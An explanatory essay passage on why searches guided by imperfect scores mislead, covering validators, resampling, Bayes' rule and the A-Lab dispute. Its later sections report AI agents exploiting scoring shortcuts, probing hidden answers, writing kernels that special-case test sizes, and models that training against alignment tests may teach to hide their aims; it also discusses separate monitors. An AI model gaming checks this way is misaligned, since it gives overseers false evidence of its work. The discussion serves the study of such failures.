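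In the docking searches described earlier, Rachman and colleagues found that molecules with better scores were more likely to be confirmed hits. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* also cites evidence that hit rates and potency improve as libraries grow. In searches like these, searching deeper gives the final validator better candidates to test.

Even a very rare fault could reverse this. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, a review of drug discovery methods, warns that larger libraries are also more likely to contain artefacts, which are molecules that score well only because of weaknesses in the docking calculation. In Rachman and colleagues' library of 2.6 billion molecules, one artefact per 9 million would have used up all 290 tests if artefacts outscored every real binder and nobody filtered them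 out. The hit rate of about one in six shows that this didn't happen, perhaps partly because of the researchers' extra checks.

### When the argument fails

The limit on tests disappears if testing is fast enough. One problem in Liu and colleagues' comparison is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Checking a proposed answer takes about 0.62 seconds, so a computer could check 20,000 of them in three and a half hours. The search could then test every proposal, and the score's ranking of them would hardly matter. By contrast, one full simulation of a photonic cavity, a tiny structure that traps light, takes about ten hours on 16 processor cores. Simulating 100 designs one after another would take six weeks, and 20,000 would take about 23 years.

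Choosing some candidates without using the score also limits its influence over what gets tested. Liu and colleagues' system *Janus* periodically sends programs to a real evaluation without ranking them first. Otherwise, a good program that all of Janus's learned scores underrated might never be tested.

A test doesn't improve the candidate it measures, but the result can improve later candidates. *Janus* uses its real evaluations to refit the learned scores, and only programs that pass a real evaluation can become parents of new ones. Its validator therefore helps create candidates as well as reject them, unlike a validator used only at the end. Even a final test can help if it gives more than a yes or no. An engineer who learns where a bridge design cracked can strengthen that part and submit the design again.

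The problem can be worse when a search generates its own candidates than in the example with a fixed pool. The earlier evolutionary search found good 300-word answers but discarded them in favour of 800-word answers with a true value of only 1. If a good answer needs a true value of at least 5, the final population contains none, so even a perfect validator with unlimited tests would not find one.

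### Why a bad score cannot corrupt a tested claim

A final validator reliably prevents false claims. Ma and Zhao prove a general version of this in their Theorem 4, which covers searches that draw their conclusions only from true evaluations, however they use learned scores to decide what to try next. With probability at least 1 − δ, every conclusion such a search certifies is correct, even if someone who knows all the true values designed the score to mislead. Researchers choose the small probability δ in advance to allow for bad luck in noisy measurements. A validator that never errs doesn't need this allowance.

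The proof gives each candidate x an interval from L(x) to U(x) that contains its true value. Only true evaluations can narrow the interval, so an untested candidate keeps the full range of possible values. The search may certify a candidate $\hat x$ as the best only when its lower limit is above the upper limit of every other candidate x. Then

$$V(x) \le U(x) < L(\hat x) \le V(\hat x).$$

The learned score affects only which intervals narrow first, and it doesn't appear in this chain. A bad score can therefore waste tests on poor candidates, and the search may run out of budget before it can certify anything, but the score can't make the search certify the wrong candidate.

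Suppose true values lie between 0 and 10. Perfect tests show that A is worth 7 and B is worth 4, but nobody tests C. These tests can't establish that A is the best, because C might be worth 10. Ma and Zhao point out that certifying the best candidate in a list requires testing every candidate at least once, unless some known structure lets a test of one provide information about others. Without such structure, 100 perfect tests can prove that a molecule works, but not that it is the best of 10,000.

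When tests are noisy, this kind of proof can take an extremely large number of evaluations. Ma and Zhao ran the full procedure on the 1,152 gradient-boosting settings described earlier and added random error to each evaluation. Certifying that a setting was within 5% of the best, measured against the full range of values, took 480,555 evaluations on average over ten runs, all of which gave a correct answer. With error-free evaluations, 1,152 would have been enough. Most of the evaluations were repeat measurements, needed to separate true differences between settings from noise.

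A bad score can still worsen a search's recommendations. In a separate experiment on the same settings, Ma and Zhao trained a linear model only on settings from the worse half of the pool and used it to choose which ones to test. The search always recommended the best setting it had tested so far. Averaged over 20 runs, its recommendations were worse than a random search's until about 320 of the 340 evaluations had been used. The bad model didn't affect the validity of the recommendations, because each rested on real evaluations.

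When Ma and Zhao relied on the biased model without verification, it predicted a value of 0.43 for the chosen setting, and the true value was 0.34. One perfect test of that setting would have corrected the prediction. But the setting also fell short of the best one by 38% of the full range, and testing it would not have reduced that loss.

### Counting predictions as measurements

The protection disappears if a search treats predictions as measurements. Ma and Zhao's Theorem 5 shows this with two candidates. The first is worth 0 and the second is worth B, the highest possible value, but the learned score swaps the two values.

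In each round, the search records one prediction for each candidate and treats it as an independent measurement, so the interval around each candidate's average narrows. The model makes the same two predictions every time, so the averages stay at exactly B and 0. Once each interval extends less than B/2 on either side of its average, the intervals no longer overlap, and the search certifies the worthless candidate. This happens with probability one and without any true evaluations.

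Suppose B is 10 and the interval after k records extends $10/\sqrt{k}$ on either side of the average. After five rounds, the first candidate's lower limit is 5.53 and the second's upper limit is 4.47, so the search declares the first one best. The intervals narrow with more records because independent errors tend to cancel in an average. But the model's error is the same every time, so repeating the prediction adds no evidence.

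Adding some true evaluations doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake. Suppose each round instead records two predictions and one perfect test for each candidate, and the search checks the intervals at the end of each round. The averages are then 6.67 and 3.33, and the intervals separate after 13 rounds. The search certifies the worthless candidate even though all 13 perfect tests of each candidate were correct.

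Ma and Zhao prove the same result for reinforcement learning, where a system may store simulated episodes alongside real ones. If the system counts both equally when it compares two policies, an inaccurate simulator can make it certify the worse policy without running any real episodes.

The theorem shows only that some searches of this kind fail, and it doesn't rule out more careful uses of predictions. For example, researchers could use true evaluations to measure the typical prediction error and widen the intervals to match. In the two-candidate case, testing each candidate once would reveal errors of 10. With intervals that wide, the search couldn't certify either candidate from predictions alone.

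### The claim, the choice and the finalists

A perfect final validator fully corrects the reported claim. In the pool of 20,000, someone who trusted the score would announce 100 successes, whereas someone who tested those 100 candidates would announce none. This matters a great deal if other people would otherwise spend years building on the false result. But the pool still contains 20 good candidates that nobody has found.

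The validator can also improve the choice among the finalists, the candidates that the search returns. It will identify the best finalist if the budget covers testing all of them, but otherwise the best may go untested.

*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) gives an example from a search for better harnesses, the code and instructions that surround a language model. The search estimated each candidate's score from a limited number of validation samples, and the researchers later tested all 60 candidates on the full set of 130. With a budget of 20% of the samples, the candidate with the highest estimate ranked 12th on the full set, with a score of 51.3%. The best candidate scored 54.7%. Testing only the candidate with the highest estimate on the full set would have measured its score correctly but missed the one that scored 3.4 points higher.

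With a budget of 7%, the top candidate scored 46.4% and the best of the 60 scored 47.8%. Even a perfect validator choosing from that pool would have done worse than the top candidate from the search with the larger budget. The comparison appears to rest on one search at each budget, so luck may explain part of the difference. Either way, full validation could not raise the result above the best candidate the search had found.

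A final validator can't improve the set of finalists it receives. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit for language models. In its version of best-of-n, the reward model selects k of the N answers instead of one, and only the best of those k counts. This is equivalent to having a perfect validator choose the best of the k answers.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Di and colleagues prove that if N is large enough for the model to have a reasonable chance of writing the best answer, there are cases where the expected loss from choosing the k highest rewards is at least proportional to

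$$\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{k}}\right\}.$$

Until the loss reaches its maximum, only the ratio of N to k matters for a given reward model. Ten times as many answers would therefore require ten times as many tests to keep this limit from rising. The limit describes the worst case, in which the reward model overrates many different wrong answers. Ordinary cases may be much better.

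Di and colleagues also tested the method on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, using a 4-billion-parameter language model. As N rose from 100 to 2,000, results tended to get worse whether the system submitted one, three or five answers.

Their remedy chooses finalists by discarding any answer that appears in less than a chosen share of the drafts, then submitting the k remaining answers with the highest rewards. They reason that a reward model is less reliable on answers that the language model rarely gives. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, with 500 drafts per problem.

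| Answers submitted | Highest rewards | Highest rewards among answers in at least 0.5% of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 89.2 |
| 3 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

Changing the finalists helped most when the system could submit only one or two answers. With ten submissions, if one method's finalists included the right answer, the other's nearly always did too, and the results differed by only 0.2 points. The filter can also discard a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Raising the cut-off to 1.5% of drafts improved the result for one submission to 87.4% but lowered it for ten to 89.8%.

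### More tests, random tests or a lower threshold

The MATH-500 results support the objection that people can test more candidates. Going from one submission to ten gained 6.4 points with the same reward model and selection method. The effect is even larger in the invented pool of 20,000, where the first 100 tests find no good candidates and the next 20 find all 20.

However, extra tests only move the peak to a larger pool. With 1,000 tests instead of 100, the search does best with about 167,000 candidates and finds nothing with 200,000 or more. At most a sixth of the tests succeed at either budget. The tester also can't tell how close success is, because 100 failures in a row look the same whether the next good candidate is in 101st place or 10,001st. Extra tests can't help if the search has already discarded every good candidate, as in the evolutionary example.

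Another suggestion is to spend some of the tests on a random sample. Suppose 50 of the 100 tests go to the top-ranked candidates and 50 to candidates chosen at random. In the pool of 20,000, this raises the expected finds from 0 to about 0.05, which means roughly a 5% chance of finding anything. In the pool of 10,000, it lowers the expected finds from 10 to about 0.05, because the 50 top-ranked candidates are the 50 overrated ones.

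Random tests work better when good candidates are common. If 5% of the pool were good, 50 random tests would find two or three. Random tests also give an unbiased estimate of how many good candidates the pool contains, but the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small and good candidates are rare. Even 100 random tests with no successes would be compatible with a share of good candidates as high as 3%, which is 30 times the true share in the example.

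Lowering the score threshold makes more candidates eligible for testing. This changes nothing if the search still tests them from the highest score down, but it can help a lot if the search chooses among them at random. The table shows the expected finds from 100 tests in the pool of 20,000.

| Eligible candidates | Share of the pool | Expected good candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.5% | 0 |
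| Top 120 | 0.6% | 16.7 |
| Top 200 | 1% | 10 |
| Top 2,000 | 10% | 1 |
| All 20,000 | 100% | 0.1 |

Choosing at random from the top 0.6% also keeps the number of finds at 16.7 in any larger pool, so searching further no longer does harm. The validator is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from sending it different candidates.

This works only because the good candidates rank just below the overrated ones. If the score scattered them at random through the rest of the pool, no threshold would yield more than about 0.1 good candidates on average. Nobody knows the best threshold before testing, but in this example it's much safer to set it too low than too high. Making the top 1% eligible instead of the top 0.6% reduces the number found from 16.7 to 10, while making only the top 0.5% eligible reduces it to zero.

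## Validators that err, share the score's flaws or guide the search

Real validators make mistakes. Unit tests miss bugs, instruments misread samples, and experts overlook errors in long arguments. A poor score makes a pass from an imperfect validator less trustworthy, though it wouldn't affect a pass from a perfect one.

### How the hit rate changes what a pass means

Suppose a validator passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and a search sends it 10,000 candidates. If the hit rate is 10%, 1,000 candidates are good and 900 of them pass, along with 450 of the 9,000 bad ones, so 67% of the candidates that pass are good. If the hit rate is 0.1%, only ten candidates are good. Nine of them pass, along with about 500 of the 9,990 bad ones, so under 2% of the candidates that pass are good.

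Bayes' rule gives the general relation. With a hit rate of h,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, describes the validator and here equals 0.90/0.05, or 18. The second factor depends on which candidates the search sends to the validator. The table shows the probability that a candidate is good after it passes one such test, or two whose errors are independent.

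| Hit rate | Good after one pass | Good after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |

A pass would be as reliable at a hit rate of 0.1% as at 10% only if the validator let through about one bad candidate in 2,200, instead of one in 20.

In the earlier example with 100 tests, the search through 10,000 candidates sent ten good ones and 90 bad ones for testing. This validator would pass nine of the good ones and four or five of the bad ones. In the pool of 20,000, all 100 finalists were bad, so about five would pass and all of them would be false positives.

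### Trying again until the tests pass

Resampling means having a language model write solutions until one passes the unit tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why resampling can't make up for weak tests.

On a given task, let g be the chance that one attempt is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. After up to K attempts, the chance of having accepted a correct solution is

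$$\left[1-(1-g-f)^K\right]\frac{g}{g+f}.$$

More attempts bring the first factor closer to 1, because some attempt eventually passes, but they don't change the second factor, the share of passing solutions that are correct. If a third of the passing solutions are wrong, a third of the accepted ones will be wrong however many attempts are made.

To measure this, Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the validator and treated a solution as correct if it passed all the tests in the extended versions of these sets, which include many more. For most models, they generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained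 only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed. For some, the share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Bayes' rule predicts part of this pattern, because a weaker model is right less often and so a solution that passes is less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues also speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code.

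Extra attempts can make results worse when tasks differ in difficulty, although the formula alone suggests they are at worst useless. Suppose that 80% of attempts are correct on the easy half of the tasks and 1% on the hard half. The validator again passes 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Nearly all easy tasks get a passing solution within a few attempts, and 99% of those solutions are correct. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where only 15% of passing solutions are correct. If a correct solution that passes earns 1 point and a wrong one that passes loses 1 point, the average result per task peaks at 0.42 with three attempts, then falls to 0.24 with 20 attempts and 0.14 with no limit.

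Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models when they penalised wrong solutions that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. At high enough penalties it was zero. But false passes rose much more slowly in some model families, which made many more attempts worthwhile when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain why these families differed.

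The models in those experiments are now old, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any validator that sometimes passes wrong answers. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs has no such ceiling, because it accepts only valid proofs. If it runs out of time and rejects a correct proof, the system can try another.

In mathematics, the usual automatic check compares only the final answer with the known one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions as well. They counted a solution as a false positive if it reached the right answer through a serious mistake, an unjustified assumption or a missing step. They had two language models of about 70 billion parameters write varying numbers of solutions to each of 90 AIME competition problems, and a reward model helped to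 choose one solution per problem.

Accuracy by both measures generally rose with more solutions, but manual accuracy rose less and stayed below automatic accuracy at every number Wang and colleagues tried. False positives were more common on harder problems and in general-purpose models than in models trained for mathematics. Replacing the human readers with a language model would not have worked well, since even GPT-4o was poor at spotting the flawed solutions. Wang and colleagues did not test the newer kind of model that reasons at length before answering. The gap between the two measures matters to someone who wants a proof or training examples, but not to someone who needs only the final number.

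### Validators that share the score's flaws

The calculations so far used one false-pass rate for all bad candidates. But the bad candidates that a search sends to the validator are those the score overrates, and these may also be more likely than other bad candidates to pass validation.

Suppose a validator passes 90% of good candidates, 5% of ordinary bad ones, and 60% of bad ones with a particular flaw that the score also misses. If a search submits ten good candidates and 90 with the flaw, nine good ones and 54 flawed ones pass, so only 14% of the passing candidates are good. If the 90 had been ordinary bad candidates, the figure would have been about 67%. Someone who had tested the validator on randomly chosen bad candidates would have measured a false-pass rate close to 5% and not expected this problem.

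Averages are a common source of shared flaws. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), an AI agent worked on the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in each region of the world. The agent started from a good version and tried to raise a global score. The model predicted too much fire in several places that seldom burn, so an obvious change was to lower its predictions. Doing so can also lower them in boreal forests, which do burn.

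In one run the agent produced two serious candidates from the same idea.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The difference in global score is within the noise of the evaluation, but the aggressive candidate badly damages the boreal predictions. This damage doesn't show in the global average because improvements elsewhere offset it. A second program, person or AI system that looked only at the global score would also choose the aggressive candidate. Repeating the evaluation more precisely wouldn't help, since the error comes from averaging across regions.

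A separate monitor, which judged candidates by their regional results, rejected the aggressive candidate and accepted the gentler one. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the monitor must be separate from the agent, because an agent that optimises a score is badly placed to notice that the score is wrong. In their experiment the monitor and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so a difference in models doesn't explain the result. The monitor's evidence and its separation from the agent may both have mattered, and a single run can't distinguish their effects. In another run, an agent without the monitor still damaged the boreal regions, although its instructions required regional checks.

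Holding back data doesn't remove a flaw that the held-back data share. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an experiment in which nine AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the strong model did as well as if trained on correct labels. On a set of chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

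Akhbari describes some of these exploits. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most frequent answer was usually right. On programming problems, they grouped solutions by the language model that had written them. Neither shortcut solves the problem of learning from a weak teacher, but both raised the score and also worked on the held-out examples. Those examples came from the same collection, where frequent answers were right for the same reasons.

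The score of 0.97 came from chat data, so the shortcuts in mathematics and programming do not show that it was false. A better check uses tasks from a different source, where the same shortcut may not work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes testing the agents' two best chat methods on datasets the agents had not seen. In an August 2026 follow-up, agents used safety benchmarks to tune methods for reducing ten kinds of undesirable behaviour. Anthropic then tested the best methods on another benchmark and in open-ended audits, and reports that the improvements carried over.

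A bad score can also look well tested when its validator shares its flaws. Researchers often check an easily computed score against labels that are just as easy to produce. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines what happens when the score and the labels come from the same few words.

One of their scores is meant to find prompts that one language model refuses to answer and another does not. It compares the first 50 characters of the two responses. A rule labels each prompt by looking for typical refusal phrases in those same 50 characters. Agreement with the labels is the probability that the score ranks a random prompt on which the models differ above a random one on which they don't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.985 against the rule's labels, but only 0.592 against those of a judge who had the complete responses.

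This happened because the two models opened their responses differently. When asked how to steal a car, one refused immediately, while the other introduced its thinking process first and refused later. Both the score and the phrase rule counted this as a disagreement, although both models refused. The same pattern appeared in 11 of the 13 prompts the rule flagged. Weon and Kang treat the case only as an illustration, because the conclusion changed when they varied the judge's labels.

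Their stronger evidence comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They kept the score, the rule and the questions the same and varied only how much of each response the score and the rule could use. With 50 characters, the score's agreement with the rule's label was 0.184 higher than its agreement with actual correctness. From 120 characters onwards, the difference was at most 0.045. At 50 characters, the score ranked responses by correctness no better than chance, yet it agreed with the rule's label more than at any other length.

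Weon and Kang propose applying the phrase rule only to the part of the response that the score did not use. Applying it to the whole response is not enough, because that includes the part the score used. Even then, some agreement can remain for reasons unrelated to what the score is meant to measure, because the opening of a response helps to predict the rest. Only three of the eleven outside cases they examined supported the check at all.

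### The A-Lab dispute

The automated laboratory that Ma and Zhao cite as a warning is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from calculations of which crystals should be stable, using data from the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and machine-learning software helped plan the experiments and interpret the results.

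The validator was X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares the measured pattern with patterns calculated for possible structures. Rietveld refinement adjusts a structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

A critique published the following year concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, as Chemistry World reported. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, the critics questioned the reliability of automated refinement and pointed out that the work had neglected compositional disorder. In a disordered crystal, two elements occupy the same kind of position at random instead of in a regular arrangement. Such a crystal can have nearly the same diffraction pattern as an ordered one. If the calculations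 predict an ordered compound and the software considers only ordered structures, a known disordered material can pass as the new ordered one, because the prediction and the test both wrongly assume an ordered structure.

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded with a reanalysis and a formal correction, *Author Correction*, which addressed whether diffraction had identified the compounds unambiguously and whether the materials were new. The correction upholds 36 of 40 reported successes and classes the other four as inconclusive. The success rate is now 63% (36 compounds from 57 targets), down from the 71% originally claimed. The team now claims only that the materials were new to the prediction platform, so other chemists may already have made them. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel" and is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic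 materials*.

The two sides still disagree about how many compounds the A-Lab identified correctly, but the original claim of novelty did not hold up. Ma and Zhao's summary, that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known, is closer to the critique than to the correction. The correction came from the original team, so it is not an independent test of the identifications. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that future campaigns confirm results with independent measurements of a different kind, which would be less likely to repeat the errors of diffraction. It also distinguishes this dispute from Cheetham and Seshadri's critique, which concerns Google DeepMind's predicted crystals rather than the A-Lab's experiments. They found little evidence that the predicted crystals were at once novel, credible and useful.

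In later work from the same laboratory, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), software identified the compounds from their diffraction patterns, and human experts then evaluated the results.

### Testing afterwards or training against the test

A validator can also become part of the search's target. AI safety researchers disagree about when this is a mistake for alignment tests, which check whether an AI model really pursues what its developers intend.

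Suppose developers have many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. They could train a model with a randomly chosen idea, test it, and if it fails, discard it and try another idea. Of every 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

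Alternatively, they could penalise models during training for failing the test. Suppose that a small change would make any misaligned model pass. Training would probably find that change, because it removes the penalty and is smaller than the change needed to make the model aligned. All 900 misaligned models would then pass along with the 100 aligned ones, so a model that passes would have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. Similarly, a surprise question in an oral exam can reveal whether students understand the subject, but if they get the question in advance, they can memorise the answer.

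The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a judgement about what training would do. Both depend on the assumptions. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass in the final test raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Retraining until a model passes is also expensive. In the first example only 18% of models pass, so developers would need between five and six training runs on average. A company that can afford only one or two full-scale runs may have to use a model that failed.

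Those who defend some training against the test point out that training affects both factors in Bayes' rule. It may make a pass less informative, but it may also make more models aligned. Suppose it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30% and lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. The probability that a model is aligned after a pass is then 56%, slightly above the 50% from resampling. Even if training makes the test uninformative, the probability is still higher than with resampling as long as more than half of the models become aligned.

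Whether training can have this effect depends partly on timing. A model early in training might not be able to deceive the test, so the penalty could shape its aims before they become fixed. The same penalty on a highly capable model might only teach it to hide its aims. Some tests could even do harm, such as one that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes, which might favour a dishonest model over an honest one with small faults. No one has measured the real probabilities for advanced AI models, so this reply shows only that training against a test can be better, not that it usually is.

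Correlated ideas also weaken the case for resampling. The calculation assumed that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, but the ideas may come from the same people and rest on the same theory. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying will eventually get a model that passes either way, so that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

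The more models fail before one passes, the less likely the passing model is to be aligned. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If one model fails and the second passes, the probability is 10%, because the failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers should therefore count the failures as well as the pass. They could also use the test on small trial models to find out which ideas work, and use only those ideas in the expensive runs.

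### How repeated use turns a validator into a second score

Random resampling uses a test result only to accept or discard a model. Most developers also use the results to decide what to try next, and the validator then starts to work like a second score.

In an extreme case, a search can learn every answer from a validator's scores. Suppose a validator consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and returns the exact number a candidate gets right. A program that knows nothing about the subject can submit any list of answers, change one answer and resubmit the list. If the total goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. Repeating this for each question gives the program a perfect score after about 1,000 changes. The agents that submitted both possible labels for a held-out example used the same method.

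Now suppose the validator reports only whether a candidate got at least 90% of the answers right. A random list has about 500 right answers, so changing one answer still produces a fail, which gives the program no information about whether the change helped.

For errors due to chance, a rough limit follows from counting. A search that receives k pass-or-fail results can see at most $2^k$ different sequences of results. If everything else is fixed, it can therefore end on at most $2^k$ different candidates. As with the optimizer's curse, the largest of N errors with standard deviation σ averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Putting $2^k$ in place of N shows that the validator's result for the final candidate is too high by at most

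$$\sigma\sqrt{2k\ln 2}$$

on average. With 1,000 test questions, σ is at most about 1.6 percentage points. One pass-or-fail result can then inflate the final figure by no more than 1.9 points, and 100 of them by no more than 19. An exact count of right answers carries about as much information as ten pass-or-fail results. After 100 exact counts, the limit is 59 points, which gives no useful protection.

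The limit grows with the square root of the amount of information, and an ordinary search will usually stay well below it. It covers only errors that come from the particular choice of questions, which new questions would correct. It does not cover a blind spot that the old and new questions share.

Language models now write kernels, small programs that carry out heavy calculations on graphics processors, and benchmarks measure how much faster each kernel runs than a reference version. According to *CompoundingKernel* (2026), kernels often contain special code for the exact array sizes in the test. *JustGoal* (2026) cites a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the known test sizes, the kernel returned its input unchanged, which is correct only if the input contains no negative numbers. It appeared to be 374 times as fast as the reference.

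Stricter tests can reverse such results. *CompoundingKernel* cites a re-evaluation in which the speed of the best model's kernels on one benchmark fell from 1.43 times that of the reference programs to 0.88 times. Another benchmark rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions as attempts to exploit the scoring. These figures show that inflated speeds are common enough to change conclusions, but not how much of the inflation came from repeated feedback and how much from what the models could guess about the tests beforehand.

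Developers can limit the problem by keeping part of the data out of the search. Akhbari describes an automated research system called AIRA₂ that divides each task's data into three parts. Agents train on the first part, and the search uses their results on the second to choose which candidates to keep. Neither the agents nor the search can use the third part until the run has ended. The search therefore has not influenced the first result on the third part, although that part can still share the other parts' flaws. If the developers change the system because of that result and rerun it on the same data, the third part also begins to guide the search.

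## Where the budget goes when the score is poor

A good validator can catch every overrated candidate, but only after money has been spent finding and testing them. A poor score wastes money in four ways: the search uses computing time to make candidates worse, the validator tests overrated candidates, the model learns nothing from some training steps, and people stop, continue or expand a search because its reported score looks good.

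### The price of a confirmed success

The total cost of a search is

$$C = K + mc,$$

where K is the cost of running the search, m is the number of true evaluations and c is the price of each. With a hit rate of h and a validator that passes a share s of good candidates, m tests confirm mhs good candidates on average. Each confirmed success therefore takes an average of

$$\frac{m}{mhs} = \frac{1}{hs}$$

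tests. The table assumes a pass rate of 90% for good candidates and a price of $1,000 a test.

| Hit rate | Tests per confirmed success | Cost of those tests | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | $11,000 | 32 |
| 1% | 111 | $111,000 | 332 |
| 0.1% | 1,111 | $1.1 million | 3,328 |

The last column matters to anyone with a fixed budget. With a hit rate of 0.1%, a team that pays for 1,111 tests still has a 37% chance of confirming no hits.

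If the validator also passes 5% of bad candidates, those 1,111 tests let through about 55 bad candidates along with the good one. Retesting everything that passed would cost about $56,000, compared with $1.1 million for the first round. Most of the money goes on rejecting candidates that the score ranked too highly. In the invented pool of 20,000, where overrated candidates took all 100 tests, the team would spend $100,000 without confirming any good candidates.

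### Where failed tests cost most

Some failed tests also take a long time. The table uses evaluation times from Liu and colleagues to show how long many tests would take if run one after another.

| Evaluation | One test | 32 tests | 1,111 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a matrix-multiplication method | 0.7 milliseconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Checking a sphere arrangement in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds | 20 seconds | 11 minutes |
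| Simulating a photonic cavity | 10 hours | 13 days | 15 months |
| Simulating a data-centre network | 11 to 27 hours | 15 to 36 days | 1.4 to 3.4 years |
| Early test of a battery cell's lifetime | 4 days | 4 months | 12 years |

If a team's hit rate were really 10%, 32 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a team that expected that rate would have good reason to doubt the score. A team checking sphere arrangements would see those failures after 20 seconds, but a team testing batteries would wait four months. If the battery team tests only at the end of its search, it will also have spent its whole search budget by then.

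Testing 50 cells at once cuts the 12 years to about three months. But the team still uses up just as many cells, and it has to choose all 50 in a batch before it sees any of their results.

### Compute spent climbing an error

In the earlier example of answers that grow too long, every round after 300 words uses computing time and makes the answers worse. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) report what may be a real case in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*. They searched for transformation programs, short pieces of code that crop, recolour or otherwise alter images before a neural network trains on them.

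Good alterations make the network more accurate, but testing a program requires training a network with it. To save time, Shrestha and colleagues trained each network for one epoch, a single pass through the training images, and used its accuracy as the score. The search uses this score as it would use a trained model's prediction, although the score is a quick measurement.

The programs came from five sources. Brute-force search tried 6,000 random combinations of standard operations on each set of images. Two language models wrote ten programs each. Versions of both models, fine-tuned on pairs of programs ordered by one-epoch score, wrote 270 each. The ten highest-scoring programs from each source then got a full 20 epochs of training. The table shows how well the one-epoch score predicted their final accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs, SVHN contains house numbers,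 and ResNet and MobileNetV2 are types of network.

| Images and network | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | −0.024 | −0.32 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.024 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.470 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, brute-force search had the highest average score of the five sources but the lowest average accuracy after 20 epochs. On SVHN, the sources ranked in nearly the same order by score as by final accuracy.

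One likely reason for the failure is that strong random alterations to images slow early learning but help later. On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment, a standard method, reached 46.7% accuracy after one epoch, compared with 58.3% for unaltered images. After 20 epochs it was ahead, with 80.4% against 76.6%. ResNet and MobileNetV2 gave the 6,000 programs similar one-epoch scores, with a correlation of 0.853, so the problem was not just noise and repeating the measurement would not have fixed it.

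The brute-force search on CIFAR-10 took about 72 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), enough time for 300 full training runs. Fully training 300 randomly chosen programs might have been a better use of the time, although the score may have helped remove some hopeless ones.

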